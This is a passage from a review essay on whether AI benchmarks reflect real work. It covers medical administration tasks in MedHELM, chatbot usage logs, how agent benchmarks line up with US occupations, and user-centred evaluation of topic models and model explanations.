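| Enter patient or treatment data into computers | NoteExtract: put a free-form care plan into a set format |
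| Develop treatment plans for patients or clients | MTSamples: write a treatment plan based on a medical report |
| Prepare official health documents or records | DischargeMe: write two parts of a discharge summary |
| Verify accuracy of patient information | Medec: find errors in medical narratives |
| Schedule patient procedures or appointments | None |
| Process medical billing information | MIMIC-IV Billing Code: assign billing codes to clinical notes |
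| Inform medical professionals regarding patient conditions and care | MIMIC-BHC: summarise a patient's hospital stay |
| Prepare scientific or technical reports or presentations | None |
| Verify that medical activities or operations meet standards | ADHD-MedEffects: check whether a note records the recommended monitoring of side effects |
| Order medical supplies or equipment | None |
| Process healthcare paperwork | ClinicReferral: answer questions about referrals to one clinic |

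Eight of the 11 activities now have at least a partial counterpart, but several of these test only a small part of the activity. For example, a hospital verifying whether care meets standards checks far more than the side effects of ADHD medication. The difficulties with "Discharge Me!" described earlier also apply here. Scheduling is the most surprising omission, because Bedi, Cui and colleagues give it as an example of a routine task that needed a new dataset. Three of the five administrative benchmarks cover referrals to a hospice, to ear, nose and throat specialists, and to a single clinic. These tasks are useful, but a hospital's administrative work is much broader.

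### Why administration needed private data

Bedi, Cui and colleagues couldn't find enough existing datasets for administration, so they worked with Stanford's hospital system to make new ones from its records. Four of the five administrative benchmarks are private, compared with ten of the other 32. This supports Blagec and colleagues' privacy explanation, since a team with access to a hospital's data could quickly produce datasets that the public literature had lacked for years.

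Other researchers can submit a model, which the team runs in a secure environment before publishing the score, but they can't read the private test items to check whether the items are realistic. The referral decisions also reflect how one American hospital system works, and another hospital might refer different patients. However, a model can't have learned the private answers from the internet, which Bedi, Cui and colleagues give as another reason for keeping 14 of the 37 benchmarks private. They also obtained some private data from abroad, including care plans from Nigeria and mental health counselling from India.

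The team added two benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA, between the preprint and the journal article, but neither improved the coverage of administration. The article describes both as exam-style datasets. They may have been included so that readers can compare MedHELM with other evaluations. But it is telling that a suite designed as an alternative to exam questions added two sets of them, both public and ready to use.

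The results are some evidence that the neglected tasks are harder for AI. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes. If administrative tasks are harder, earlier benchmarks that left them out made models look better prepared for hospital work than they were. However, the two categories were scored differently. A jury of three language models rated the clinical notes for accuracy, completeness and clarity, so a plausible but imperfect note could still score well, whereas administrative answers got no credit unless they matched stored ones.

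Scores also varied widely within the administrative category. Most of the models scored about 0.9 on the clinic referral questions, but none scored above 0.35 on billing codes. The category evidently covers more than one ability, so someone choosing a model for billing would learn little from the category average.

### Medical evaluation in 2026

MedHELM has grown beyond its original team into a collaboration across several institutions and is now developed independently of HELM, according to its download page on PyPI. Other benchmarks come closer to clinicians' work by testing agents, which can act inside a copy of a hospital's record system. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes MedAgentBench, in which agents retrieve patient data, order tests and prescribe medication. Only about one study in the *JAMA* review tested prescribing.

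*PhysicianBench* (2026) contains 100 tasks based on real consultation cases, written by physicians and reviewed by other physicians, with 670 checkpoints to measure how far an agent gets. As of May 2026, the best of 12 agents completed 46% of the tasks, and only 28% reliably over repeated attempts, though newer models may do better. The cases resemble electronic consultations, where a doctor asks a specialist for advice through the record system. *PhysicianBench* leaves discharge summaries, medication management and other inpatient work for later versions, so a high score would not show how well an agent would perform on a ward.

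Tests have begun to cover administrative work as well. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, also from May 2026, concerns questions that hospital administrators ask of patient records, such as how many patients are on the wards or how much equipment is in stock. Administrators often have to wait for a data analyst to write the database query. The task is unglamorous but has an obvious user, and clinicians would probably not have suggested it for a list of clinical needs.

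Published research as a whole has changed less than these examples might suggest. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies, published between January 2024 and May 2026, of health care systems that look up documents before answering. The most common application was answering clinical questions (56.7%), followed by decision support (44.6%), and a study could count under both. In 89.2% of the studies, all testing was offline. The other 17 (10.8%) tested a system as part of a clinical workflow, in a prospective study or in actual use.

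These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the *JAMA* review, because systems that look up documents are well suited to answering questions, so a review of them will find a lot of question answering. That doesn't as easily explain why tests in clinical settings are rare, since these systems could also be tested in hospitals. *Large language models in healthcare*, a broader review from September 2026, also found mostly retrospective studies, controlled benchmarks and simulated tasks, with relatively few prospective evaluations in routine care. It suggests that coding and billing support may be among the lower-risk uses to introduce first, but there is still little evidence on their long-term effects or costs.

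Exam-style questions are also still in use. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) tested 172 open-source models on 326,000 medical questions from 93 datasets. A collection this large can be used to compare models' medical knowledge very precisely, but not their ability to do other clinical work.

Even a benchmark that covered clinicians' work better would not show that a system is ready for a hospital. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while some with modest benchmark scores have helped patients or staff. It recommends using benchmarks to find promising models, but not to justify deploying them.

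## Do benchmark tasks match how people use AI and what workers do?

Few fields have a survey like the one in which health workers rated the activities they would hand over to a machine. To check benchmarks across many kinds of work, researchers have mostly relied instead on usage logs, which record what people ask AI systems to do, and occupational statistics, which give the number of people in each job and their pay. O*NET adds descriptions of the work.

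Logs contain only what people already ask current tools to do. If a chatbot does a task badly, or an employer forbids staff to use chatbots for it, few requests for that task will appear in the logs, however much people need the help. Employment figures cover jobs whether or not AI could help with them, so they include millions of cooks and lorry drivers. They leave out unpaid tasks, such as planning a holiday.

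A benchmark based on how people use AI can have a quite different mix of tasks from one based on what workers do. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic surveyed users of its chatbot Claude and linked about 9,700 responses to samples of the same people's sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, and management occupations account for 7% of US employment. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for things other than managing. A designer could therefore defend giving management 4%, 7% or 23% of a benchmark, depending on whether they relied on sessions, employment or respondents' occupations.

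### Datasets and chatbot requests in 2023

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of research datasets with real requests. Ouyang and colleagues took conversations with OpenAI's models from ShareGPT, a public collection, and split them into 94,145 samples. They compared these with 2,911 datasets from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models. Hugging Face had about 50,000 datasets at the time, but they excluded any that lacked a suitable licence, weren't in English, involved images or other media, or didn't work.

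GPT-4 labelled each ShareGPT sample by identifying its subject, summarising the request in a sentence and then naming the type of task. This produced 13,783 task types, many of them near-duplicates such as "cooking tips" and "recipe suggestions", which the researchers merged using rules, a measure of text similarity and a manual check. Three graduate students reviewed 100 samples, scoring each label 0 if incorrect, 1 if partly correct and 2 if correct. The average was 1.76 and no label scored 0, so about a quarter of the ratings must have been "partly correct". The labels are good enough for broad categories, but less so for differences of a percentage point or two.

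Question answering and text classification made up more than two thirds of the datasets, but almost all the users wanted the model to write something freely or in a form they specified. Ouyang and colleagues identified six kinds of request, together about 23% of the total, that researchers had neglected or treated differently: analysis (7.3%), evaluation (4%), discussion (3.8%), advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%). In one planning request, a parent wanted a route from London to Nice and back to Calais in an electric car, with fixed dates at some stops, time to charge and no more than five hours' driving a day.

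"Question answering" and "advice" are hard to compare directly, because the first describes the form of a test and the second describes what a user wants. People usually ask for advice with a question, so a question-answering dataset could in principle be full of such requests. In practice this seems unlikely, since over 80% of the datasets used text from Wikipedia or the news, which wouldn't contain a good answer for the parent with the electric car. Each dataset also counted once, however many researchers used it, so the figures describe what researchers had published, which may differ from what they used to judge models.

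Existing tests matched coding requests better. Users asked for help with code in about a fifth of the samples, and many of these requests resembled tests in which a model writes or repairs a program. The tests seldom covered requests to simplify a program or advise on which design to follow.

The main weakness is that the conversations came from ShareGPT, a browser extension whose users chose which ones to upload. They probably shared exchanges that were impressive or useful to others and left out dull or private ones. People who installed the extension are also likely to be more technical than most, which may explain why technology was the largest subject, at about a quarter. The study is therefore better evidence that people made certain requests than of how common those requests were.

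### Capabilities without a benchmark

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared AI use with the benchmarks that companies cite when they release a model. They started with a Danish study of more than 18,000 workers in 11 occupations and selected the tasks that a chatbot could help people finish in half the time. They sorted these tasks into six capabilities: summarisation, technical assistance, reviewing work, data structuring (such as converting references to another style), generating text or ideas, and finding information.

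To check the categories, they turned to a dataset in which Anthropic had matched over four million Claude prompts to O*NET tasks. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of all use, and each fitted at least one capability. Weighted by use, technical assistance applied to 65.1% of this work and reviewing to 58.9%, while data structuring applied to only 4.0%. (A task can involve several capabilities, so the figures add up to more than 100%.)

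Miller and Tang then examined about 20 benchmarks named by seven AI companies. These covered technical assistance, finding information and summarisation. They then searched more widely and found two tests of generation, but no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data.

The apparent gap in benchmarks for reviewing depends heavily on how Miller and Tang drew their categories. Their example of a task that involves both technical assistance and reviewing is modifying software to correct errors, which several coding benchmarks already test. Researchers have also built enough code review benchmarks to fill a survey, even if companies don't cite them in announcements. The gap is clearer in reviewing prose, such as checking whether an email has the right tone. Miller and Tang also worked from Anthropic's task labels and made up an example prompt for each, so they couldn't check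 what users had asked for.

They also cite a survey in which 88% of employees who use AI at work are in non-technical jobs, yet nearly two thirds of the heavily used tasks in Anthropic's data involve technical assistance. They suggest that programmers go back and forth with the model many times, while a teacher or shop assistant may ask only now and then. A benchmark weighted by the number of prompts will therefore favour heavy users and look quite different from one weighted by the number of people.

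### What newer logs add

AI companies have since published much larger studies of their own logs, including OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* in September 2025. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, about 70% of queries were unrelated to work, and eight in ten work-related messages involved either getting and interpreting information or making decisions and solving problems.

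In October 2026, OpenAI released data on consumers' use of ChatGPT for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026). Decision-making was the largest US category, with 21.6% of work requests (Rijo, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, 2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, and computer tasks fell to 6.7%. For ChatGPT use as a whole, practical advice ranked first at 28.1%, and coding help accounted for only 4.6% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026).

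This supports Ouyang and colleagues' main point, because advice now makes up far more of the requests than the 3% they found, though the categories differ. It also seems to contradict their finding that a fifth of requests were about code. Part of the difference may come from who uploaded conversations to ShareGPT. Programmers have also moved to specialised tools, so their requests no longer appear in ordinary ChatGPT logs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. A benchmark designer who looked only at ChatGPT logs would therefore underestimate how many people want help with programming.

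Claude's logs show yet another mix of uses. In the June 2026 report, computing and mathematics account for roughly 30% of use. Anthropic also classified what each conversation produced in its chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer office tasks. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and other technical work together made up about a sixth. When people used these products for work, documents and reports were the most common result, at 20%, whereas many benchmarks still require a short answer that software can check by matching.

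Even within one profession, measured AI use differs by product. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis was the most common activity, accounting for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in its coding tool. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 academic scientists with a special ChatGPT plan. For the average scientist, reading and writing made up over half of scientific messages. The studies classified different units (sessions and messages), their users probably differ, and scientists may use one product for data and another for text.

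The Claude study also compared use with need, which few studies of logs do. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their time on data analysis, but surveyed scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that a language model scored how well AI could do each research task. For the top-scoring fifth of tasks, the share of Claude use was two to four times the share of research time. Scientists hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which included most of the physical work.

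People use AI for tasks it does well, so usage logs are a poor guide to what benchmark designers have neglected. Companies train models to do well on benchmarks, the models improve at those tasks, and people then use them for those tasks more. The original choice of benchmarks will then look justified to a designer who checks the logs. A task that nobody tested may be rare in the logs because models have not improved at it.

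### Whose job is it?

Logs and employment figures are also hard to match because a request doesn't show the user's occupation. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* compares work-related messages with users' occupations, leaving out activities common to most jobs, such as writing and scheduling. Of the rest, 43.5% belonged to an occupation other than the user's own. The study covered more than 800,000 messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs* lists contract reviews and website repairs among the tasks that users had once left to specialists.

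Employment figures would therefore underestimate the demand for legal help, since many people who want a contract reviewed aren't lawyers. Consistent with this, a study by a Stanford laboratory found that over half of Claude conversations involved handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research*, 2026).

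Anthropic let the Stanford team and two other outside groups study about 250,000 conversations without reading them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups saw only the resulting categories and percentages. The researchers had first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection that leans towards casual and creative chats. Some questions that worked well there sorted the Claude conversations into misleading categories. A designer who develops a task list from public chats could be misled in the same way by assuming that it describes use at work.

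Benchmark designers can't easily avoid this problem, because AI companies tend to publish totals without the conversations behind them, as Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* points out. A designer can learn from a total that decisions are common, but not what a typical decision looks like or what information the user supplied. One alternative is to recruit users directly. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations with researchers for a year. Health was the most common subject, accounting for about one conversation in ten. These volunteers may not be typical, but they agreed to share a year of conversations rather than choosing single ones to upload.

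Surveys avoid some of these difficulties by asking people about both their jobs and their use of AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) did this with a nationally representative sample of US workers in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They argue that studies of chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities common to many occupations. "Making decisions" is probably one such activity, since nurses, plumbers and chief executives all do it. They also found that AI use is "widespread but shallow", meaning that people use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Chat logs therefore describe only some of the people who do a given task, and the others may do it differently or have reasons for avoiding AI.

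### Agent benchmarks and US jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied code completion) makes the most detailed comparison with employment. It compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. To be included, a benchmark had to test an agent, meaning a system that acts step by step in an environment such as a web browser, and at least some of its tasks had to resemble real work.

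Wang and colleagues described work in two ways, both based on O*NET. The first divides work into 23 job families, such as legal occupations, and then into occupations and tasks. The second ignores occupations and lists 41 work activities, such as "Getting Information", which they call skills. Their employment figures come from federal statistics on the number of workers and the median pay in each occupation. They also used a language model to label each O*NET task as digital or physical, and used the labels to calculate the digital share of each job family.

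GPT-5 then matched each benchmark task to every job family and activity that seemed relevant. To save money, Wang and colleagues used only a sample of tasks from the larger benchmarks, adding five at a time until new ones contributed almost no new categories. They ended up with 10,288 tasks.

The paper gives two accounts of the human check. The main text describes 90 examples and two annotators, who agreed with the model on 90.9% of job families and 89.3% of activities. An appendix describes 20 examples from each benchmark and three graduate students, with agreement of 92% and 93%. In both accounts, the annotators agreed with the model about nine times in ten, which is accurate enough to establish a large imbalance. Many of the disagreements came from vague instructions, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing.

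Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks were "overwhelmingly concentrated" in computing and mathematics, a job family that they say accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Anthropic gives 4% for the same family, also from federal statistics. The figures may differ because O*NET splits some official occupations into several, so adding up employment across them can count the same workers more than once. The lower figure would make the imbalance larger.

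Other job families that involve a lot of computer work had very few tasks:

| Job family | Share of the family's own work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The two columns measure different things, so they shouldn't be expected to match. Legal tasks make up only 0.3% of the 19,179 examples in this count, or about 60 across 43 benchmarks, though law is a small profession and even a proportional benchmark would contain few of them. (The count exceeds the number of sampled tasks, presumably because a task counts once for every job family it fits.) Management's share of the examples is about a fifth of the 7% employment share that Anthropic gives. The gap is larger when measured by total pay, because managers earn more than most workers.

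Digital tasks also aren't always suitable for AI. A manager can settle a dispute between two employees by email, but whether it works may depend on the manager's authority and on what the people involved remember of past events. In Anthropic's survey, many respondents, especially those with long experience, named judgement and management as things AI can't do. But decisions were the largest category of work requests to ChatGPT in the United States. People in many occupations evidently want help with decisions, which managers make all day, even though few sessions count as management.

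These results apply only to agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues left out single-step tests, such as classifying a document, because they wanted to know whether a system could complete a piece of work from start to finish. They acknowledge that many of the neglected fields already have plenty of single-step tests. Law may therefore have many more benchmarks than the 0.3% suggests, but few that require an agent to complete a whole legal task. The results for physical work need more caution because the team found only two suitable robotics datasets.

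### Why the benchmarks cover more skills than fields

Wang and colleagues also calculated coverage, which is the share of a list of real activities for which a benchmark has at least one task. If $T$ is a list of categories and $\varphi(E)$ is the set of categories that the examples $E$ match, then coverage is

$$c(E,T) = \frac{|\varphi(E)|}{|T|}.$$

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills, which is consistent with 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. Skills have higher coverage because they recur across occupations. For example, comparing two suppliers' quotes and writing a recommendation might fit only one or two job families, but the agent has to get information, analyse it, make a decision and communicate the result, which adds four activities. Many O*NET activities can also be either digital or physical, so a computer task can count towards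 an activity that most workers carry out by hand.

The following counts come from converting the published percentages for some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families (of 23) | Activities (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| WorkArena | 16,833 | 6 | 9 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 3 | 6 |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 2 | 5 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 13 | 35 |

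A benchmark's coverage evidently depends much less on the number of tasks than on where they come from. GDPval, whose designers started from a list of occupations, covers more with 220 tasks than WebShop does with over 12,000 shopping tasks. The other 42 benchmarks together add only two job families to the 11 that GDPval covers.

However, coverage is a generous measure, because one example is enough to count a category as covered. Legal work, with about 60 examples, counts as much as computing. The categories are also broad, and coverage of individual occupations would probably be much lower, just as MedHELM covers every subcategory of medical work but far fewer of the individual tasks.

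Benchmark examples are concentrated in two activities, getting information and working with computers, which Wang and colleagues say represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. The average share across the 41 activities is about 2.4%, so both are ordinary or slightly above average. The stronger evidence of a mismatch is that few tasks involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. Many tasks are also narrow. Of all tasks, 27.0% require only one skill, and most tasks outside computing, business and office work have few steps.

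### Is convenience the reason?

Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" drives this pattern more than employment or economic value. In their view, designers favour fields where they can easily write clear instructions and check the results. They infer this from the distribution of tasks and didn't ask designers why they chose those tasks. The distribution fits this explanation, since programming meets both conditions and management often meets neither, but it could have other causes.

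Reasons that some designers have given elsewhere support the inference. ScienceAgentBench, one of the 43 benchmarks, accepts only Python answers partly because they are easier to check. OSWorld 2.0, which is not among the 43, dropped some tasks partly because they were hard to check. These cases show that convenience removes or reshapes some tasks, but not that it explains most of the imbalance. Designers who write code for a living would probably produce many programming tasks even if legal work were just as easy to score.

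Demand is another possible cause. Computing is overrepresented in Claude's logs as well, so a company that builds coding benchmarks may be serving its customers. Demand is hard to separate from convenience because companies can most easily train models on tasks that software can check, and people use AI more for tasks it does well.

The best defence of concentrating on programming is that the skill carries over to other work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this argument, noting that people can use software for tasks in many fields. An agent that writes good code could help an accountant reconcile records or a manager build a forecast. Johnston and colleagues provide some evidence that use of Codex, which OpenAI originally designed for software development, grew fastest among people who aren't developers. At OpenAI itself, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as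 much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting both Codex and ChatGPT. But OpenAI's lawyers aren't typical, and the amount of text an agent produces is a poor measure of the text's quality.

A coding score doesn't necessarily predict how well an agent will do legal work, even if coding agents are useful to lawyers. Reviewing a contract may require little or no code, and the difficult part may be knowing which risks the client would accept. Wang and colleagues examined records of agents' attempts at the benchmark tasks and found that agents did best on self-contained work and had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but the finding is a reason not to assume that programming skill carries over to everything else.

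A direct test would give the same agents both programming tasks and tasks from another field, such as management, then compare how the agents rank on each. It would have to include agents built on models of similar size, since differences in size alone can make the two rankings agree. Existing results are of little use for this because, as Wang and colleagues found, different benchmarks often test different models inside different agent software. The few benchmarks where they could make fair comparisons were mostly about coding.

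## Can a benchmark have the right task and the wrong test?

Adding more management and legal tasks to agent benchmarks would improve their coverage, but someone would still have to decide what the agent receives, what it must produce and what counts as success. If these decisions are poor, a benchmark based on real work can end up testing something nobody does. Researchers discovered this by going back to the applications in two technical fields: topic modelling, which groups documents by theme, and the explanation of machine-learning models' decisions.

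### What social scientists do with topic models

*PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) describes content analysis, a common method in the social sciences, using the example of a political scientist who wants to know whether donations change what politicians talk about. The researcher reads a sample of speeches, notes the categories that emerge, such as healthcare and taxation, and settles on a final list. They then assign the remaining speeches to those categories. They need these assignments to check whether a legislator talked more about healthcare after receiving money from a pharmaceutical company.

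A topic model does part of this automatically. It represents each topic $k$ as a set of word probabilities and gives each document $d$ a score $\theta_{dk}$ for how strongly the document belongs to that topic. The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), from 2003. In a collection of US legislation, one topic might have "doctor", "medicine", "health" and "patient" as its most probable words, and the Affordable Care Act might score highly on it. The model doesn't name the topic, so the researcher has to read the words and documents and decide what they have in common. The name matters because "healthcare" and "medical research" could lead to quite different conclusions about what a donation achieved.

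### Scoring lists of words

People who develop topic models need a quick way to compare them. They first used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but a 2009 experiment found that this was a poor guide to which topics made sense to people. Developers then turned to coherence, which measures how often a topic's most probable words appear near each other in a large reference collection, such as Wikipedia. The usual version is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words $w_i$ and $w_j$, it is

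$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)},$$

where $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the probability that both words appear in the same short stretch of text, typically ten words long. Suppose "doctor" and "patient" each appear in 1% of these stretches. By chance, they would appear together in 0.01% of them, which would give an NPMI of 0. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, the NPMI is about 0.74. A topic's coherence combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

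Developers had some reason to trust this score because a 2014 study found that it correlated with human judgements, but that study used classical models like LDA. Newer neural topic models often use word representations that are mathematically close to the statistics behind NPMI, so they could score well without giving readers a better account of the documents.

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that proposed neural topic models. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Of those that used automated coherence, fewer than a third specified the reference collection, although the choice affects the result. Only five papers tuned all the models they compared.

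Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing experiment. They trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles, preparing the text the same way and trying the same number of settings for each model. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic in two ways. In the rating task, they rated how related a topic's top ten words were on a three-point scale. In the intrusion task, they had to pick out a word from another topic that had been mixed in with five of the top words. The intruder should be easier to spot when the other words share a clear theme.

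A neural model called Dirichlet-VAE was the clear winner by NPMI, and LDA came second. Human judgements produced no clear winner, since Dirichlet-VAE did better on intrusion and LDA on ratings. To estimate how often a developer would be misled, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and compared them as if they came from different models. Even with the best coherence measure, about a fifth of the differences that looked statistically significant corresponded to no meaningful difference in human judgements.

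Four of the *New York Times* topics show what went wrong:

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Average rating (1–3) | Workers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, listed, kitchen, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

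The topic with the highest NPMI consists of financial abbreviations, which often appear together in the newspaper but mean little to most readers. Dirichlet-VAE produced many such topics. Workers said they knew the words in its topics about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. The human tests had problems too. Most workers couldn't find the intruder in the topic about bedrooms and taxes, but a researcher who knew the newspaper would probably recognise the words as coming from property listings.

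Excluding workers who didn't know the words didn't solve the problem, and Hoyle and colleagues suggested that the human tests might need rethinking too. Social scientists rarely need to rate a list of ten words without seeing the documents, so the developers had been using an automated substitute for a human task that was itself a poor substitute for content analysis. Hoyle and colleagues called for tests that start from users' needs, and pointed out that content analysis has no generic collection of documents or generic analyst.

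### A test modelled on content analysis

Four years later, an overlapping team built such a test, called ProxAnn. Each participant works on one topic, in three steps:

1. **Label.** The participant reads 15 keywords and seven documents that score highly on the topic, then writes a name for the category.
2. **Fit.** The participant reads seven more documents, chosen from across the range of the model's scores, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each one fits the category.
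3. **Rank.** The participant puts these documents in order, from most to least representative of the category.

A topic model does well if its scores put the documents in roughly the same order as the participant does. ProxAnn measures this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of document pairs that are in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Seven documents make 21 pairs, so if 16 are in the same order and five are in the opposite order, $\tau$ is $11/21$, or about 0.52. A topic whose keywords go together well will still do badly if readers can't apply the resulting category to its documents, as they would need to in a real study.

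Hoyle and colleagues tried this on LDA and two newer models, the Contextualized Topic Model (CTM) and BERTopic, and found that LDA did at least as well as the newer models. They used eight topics per model from each of two collections, Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills, and recruited at least four crowdworkers per topic. On Wikipedia, LDA matched human judgements best, followed by CTM and then BERTopic. Some of BERTopic's topics correlated negatively with the human judgements.

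Low scores could also have meant that the instructions were confusing. To check this, Hoyle and colleagues ran a pilot with groups of articles based on Wikipedia's categories. Participants agreed closely, scoring 0.80 for Fit and 0.86 for Rank on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so they evidently understood the instructions. Agreement about the models' topics was usually lower, especially for the congressional bills, where it was between 0.31 and 0.37 for Fit.

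Recruiting people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so ProxAnn also has an automated version in which a language model follows the same steps. For Fit, it doesn't simply take the model's most likely rating. It multiplies each rating $s$ from 1 to 5 by the probability that the language model assigns to it and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s).$$

For Rank, the language model compares two documents at a time, and a statistical procedure turns its 21 choices into a score for each document. The team repeated the whole process five times and averaged the results.

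Hoyle and colleagues then checked whether the language model could replace a human participant. They left out one person at a time and compared how closely that person and the language model matched everyone else. On individual documents, the estimated probability that GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen person was between 0.56 and 0.71, depending on the step and the collection. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the probability was only 0.22 for Fit on Wikipedia. The substitute therefore needs retesting whenever someone changes its language model.

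Ranking topics from best to worst was harder. On Wikipedia, the strongest language model's Fit rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with the human rankings, and for the bills the best result was 0.34. Both were higher than the correlations between one person's rankings and the rest, which were 0.41 and 0.09. NPMI's correlations with the human rankings ranged from −0.18 to 0.01 across both steps and collections, so choosing topics by NPMI would have worked about as well as choosing them at random.

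ProxAnn's test is much closer to how people use topic models than rating words is, but it has two important limitations. The language model stands in for only one person, so it can't show disagreement between people, which is a strong sign that a topic is unclear. And the crowdworkers who took part weren't trying to answer a research question, whereas a political scientist using a topic model reads the same documents with a purpose and considerable background knowledge.

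### Two realistic tests with different winners

Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the TENOR of Labeling*, tested topic models as part of a working tool for content analysis. Users see documents sorted by topic, along with each topic's keywords, and create their own labels. A classifier learns from these labels, applies them to the rest of the collection, and suggests documents that are hard for it to classify. Li and colleagues then compared the classifier's output with existing categories, which for the congressional bills were ones that political scientists had agreed on. They used three measures of similarity because each has a weakness. Purity, for example, is perfect if a user gives every document a different label.

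In simulations with five topic models, CTM did best on both collections, even though its coherence was the lowest of the five on one of them, a set of newsgroup posts. The Embedded Topic Model had higher coherence than LDA on both collections but did worst in the simulations. Li and colleagues then gave 60 people an hour each to label congressional bills. People with a topic model did better than those without one, and people with CTM did best. In a pilot with six experts on disaster planning, CTM beat LDA on two of the three measures, but three people per model is too few to show which model is better.

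Both studies suggest that coherence is a poor guide to usefulness, though the teams shared a member, so their agreement isn't fully independent. But LDA outperformed CTM in the ProxAnn study and did worse than CTM in Li and colleagues' study, perhaps because the two studies tested different parts of content analysis. ProxAnn checks whether a model's scores agree with how a reader applies a category. Li and colleagues tested whether a model helps people invent labels and helps a classifier apply them. CTM's narrow topics can look odd in a list, but they gave people more specific ideas for labels. Even "content analysis" is therefore too broad to define a benchmark task, and a benchmark designer would need to say which part of it the score represents.

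### Explanations without users

Many machine-learning models are too complex for people to follow, so researchers have developed methods that explain a decision after the model has made it. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed. For example, they might show that a payment looked suspicious mainly because of its delivery address. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a widely used classification of ways to test such explanations in 2017:

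- Application-grounded tests have real users do a real task with the explanations.
- Human-grounded tests have people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation.
- Functionally grounded tests involve no people and instead calculate, for example, how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour.

The simplified tasks are proxy tasks, and in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with pictures of meals, one such task favoured the wrong explanations. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that a proxy task can fail to test whether a person knows when the AI is likely to be wrong. Someone who makes decisions with AI advice needs to know this, but a person can predict an AI's output perfectly without knowing it.

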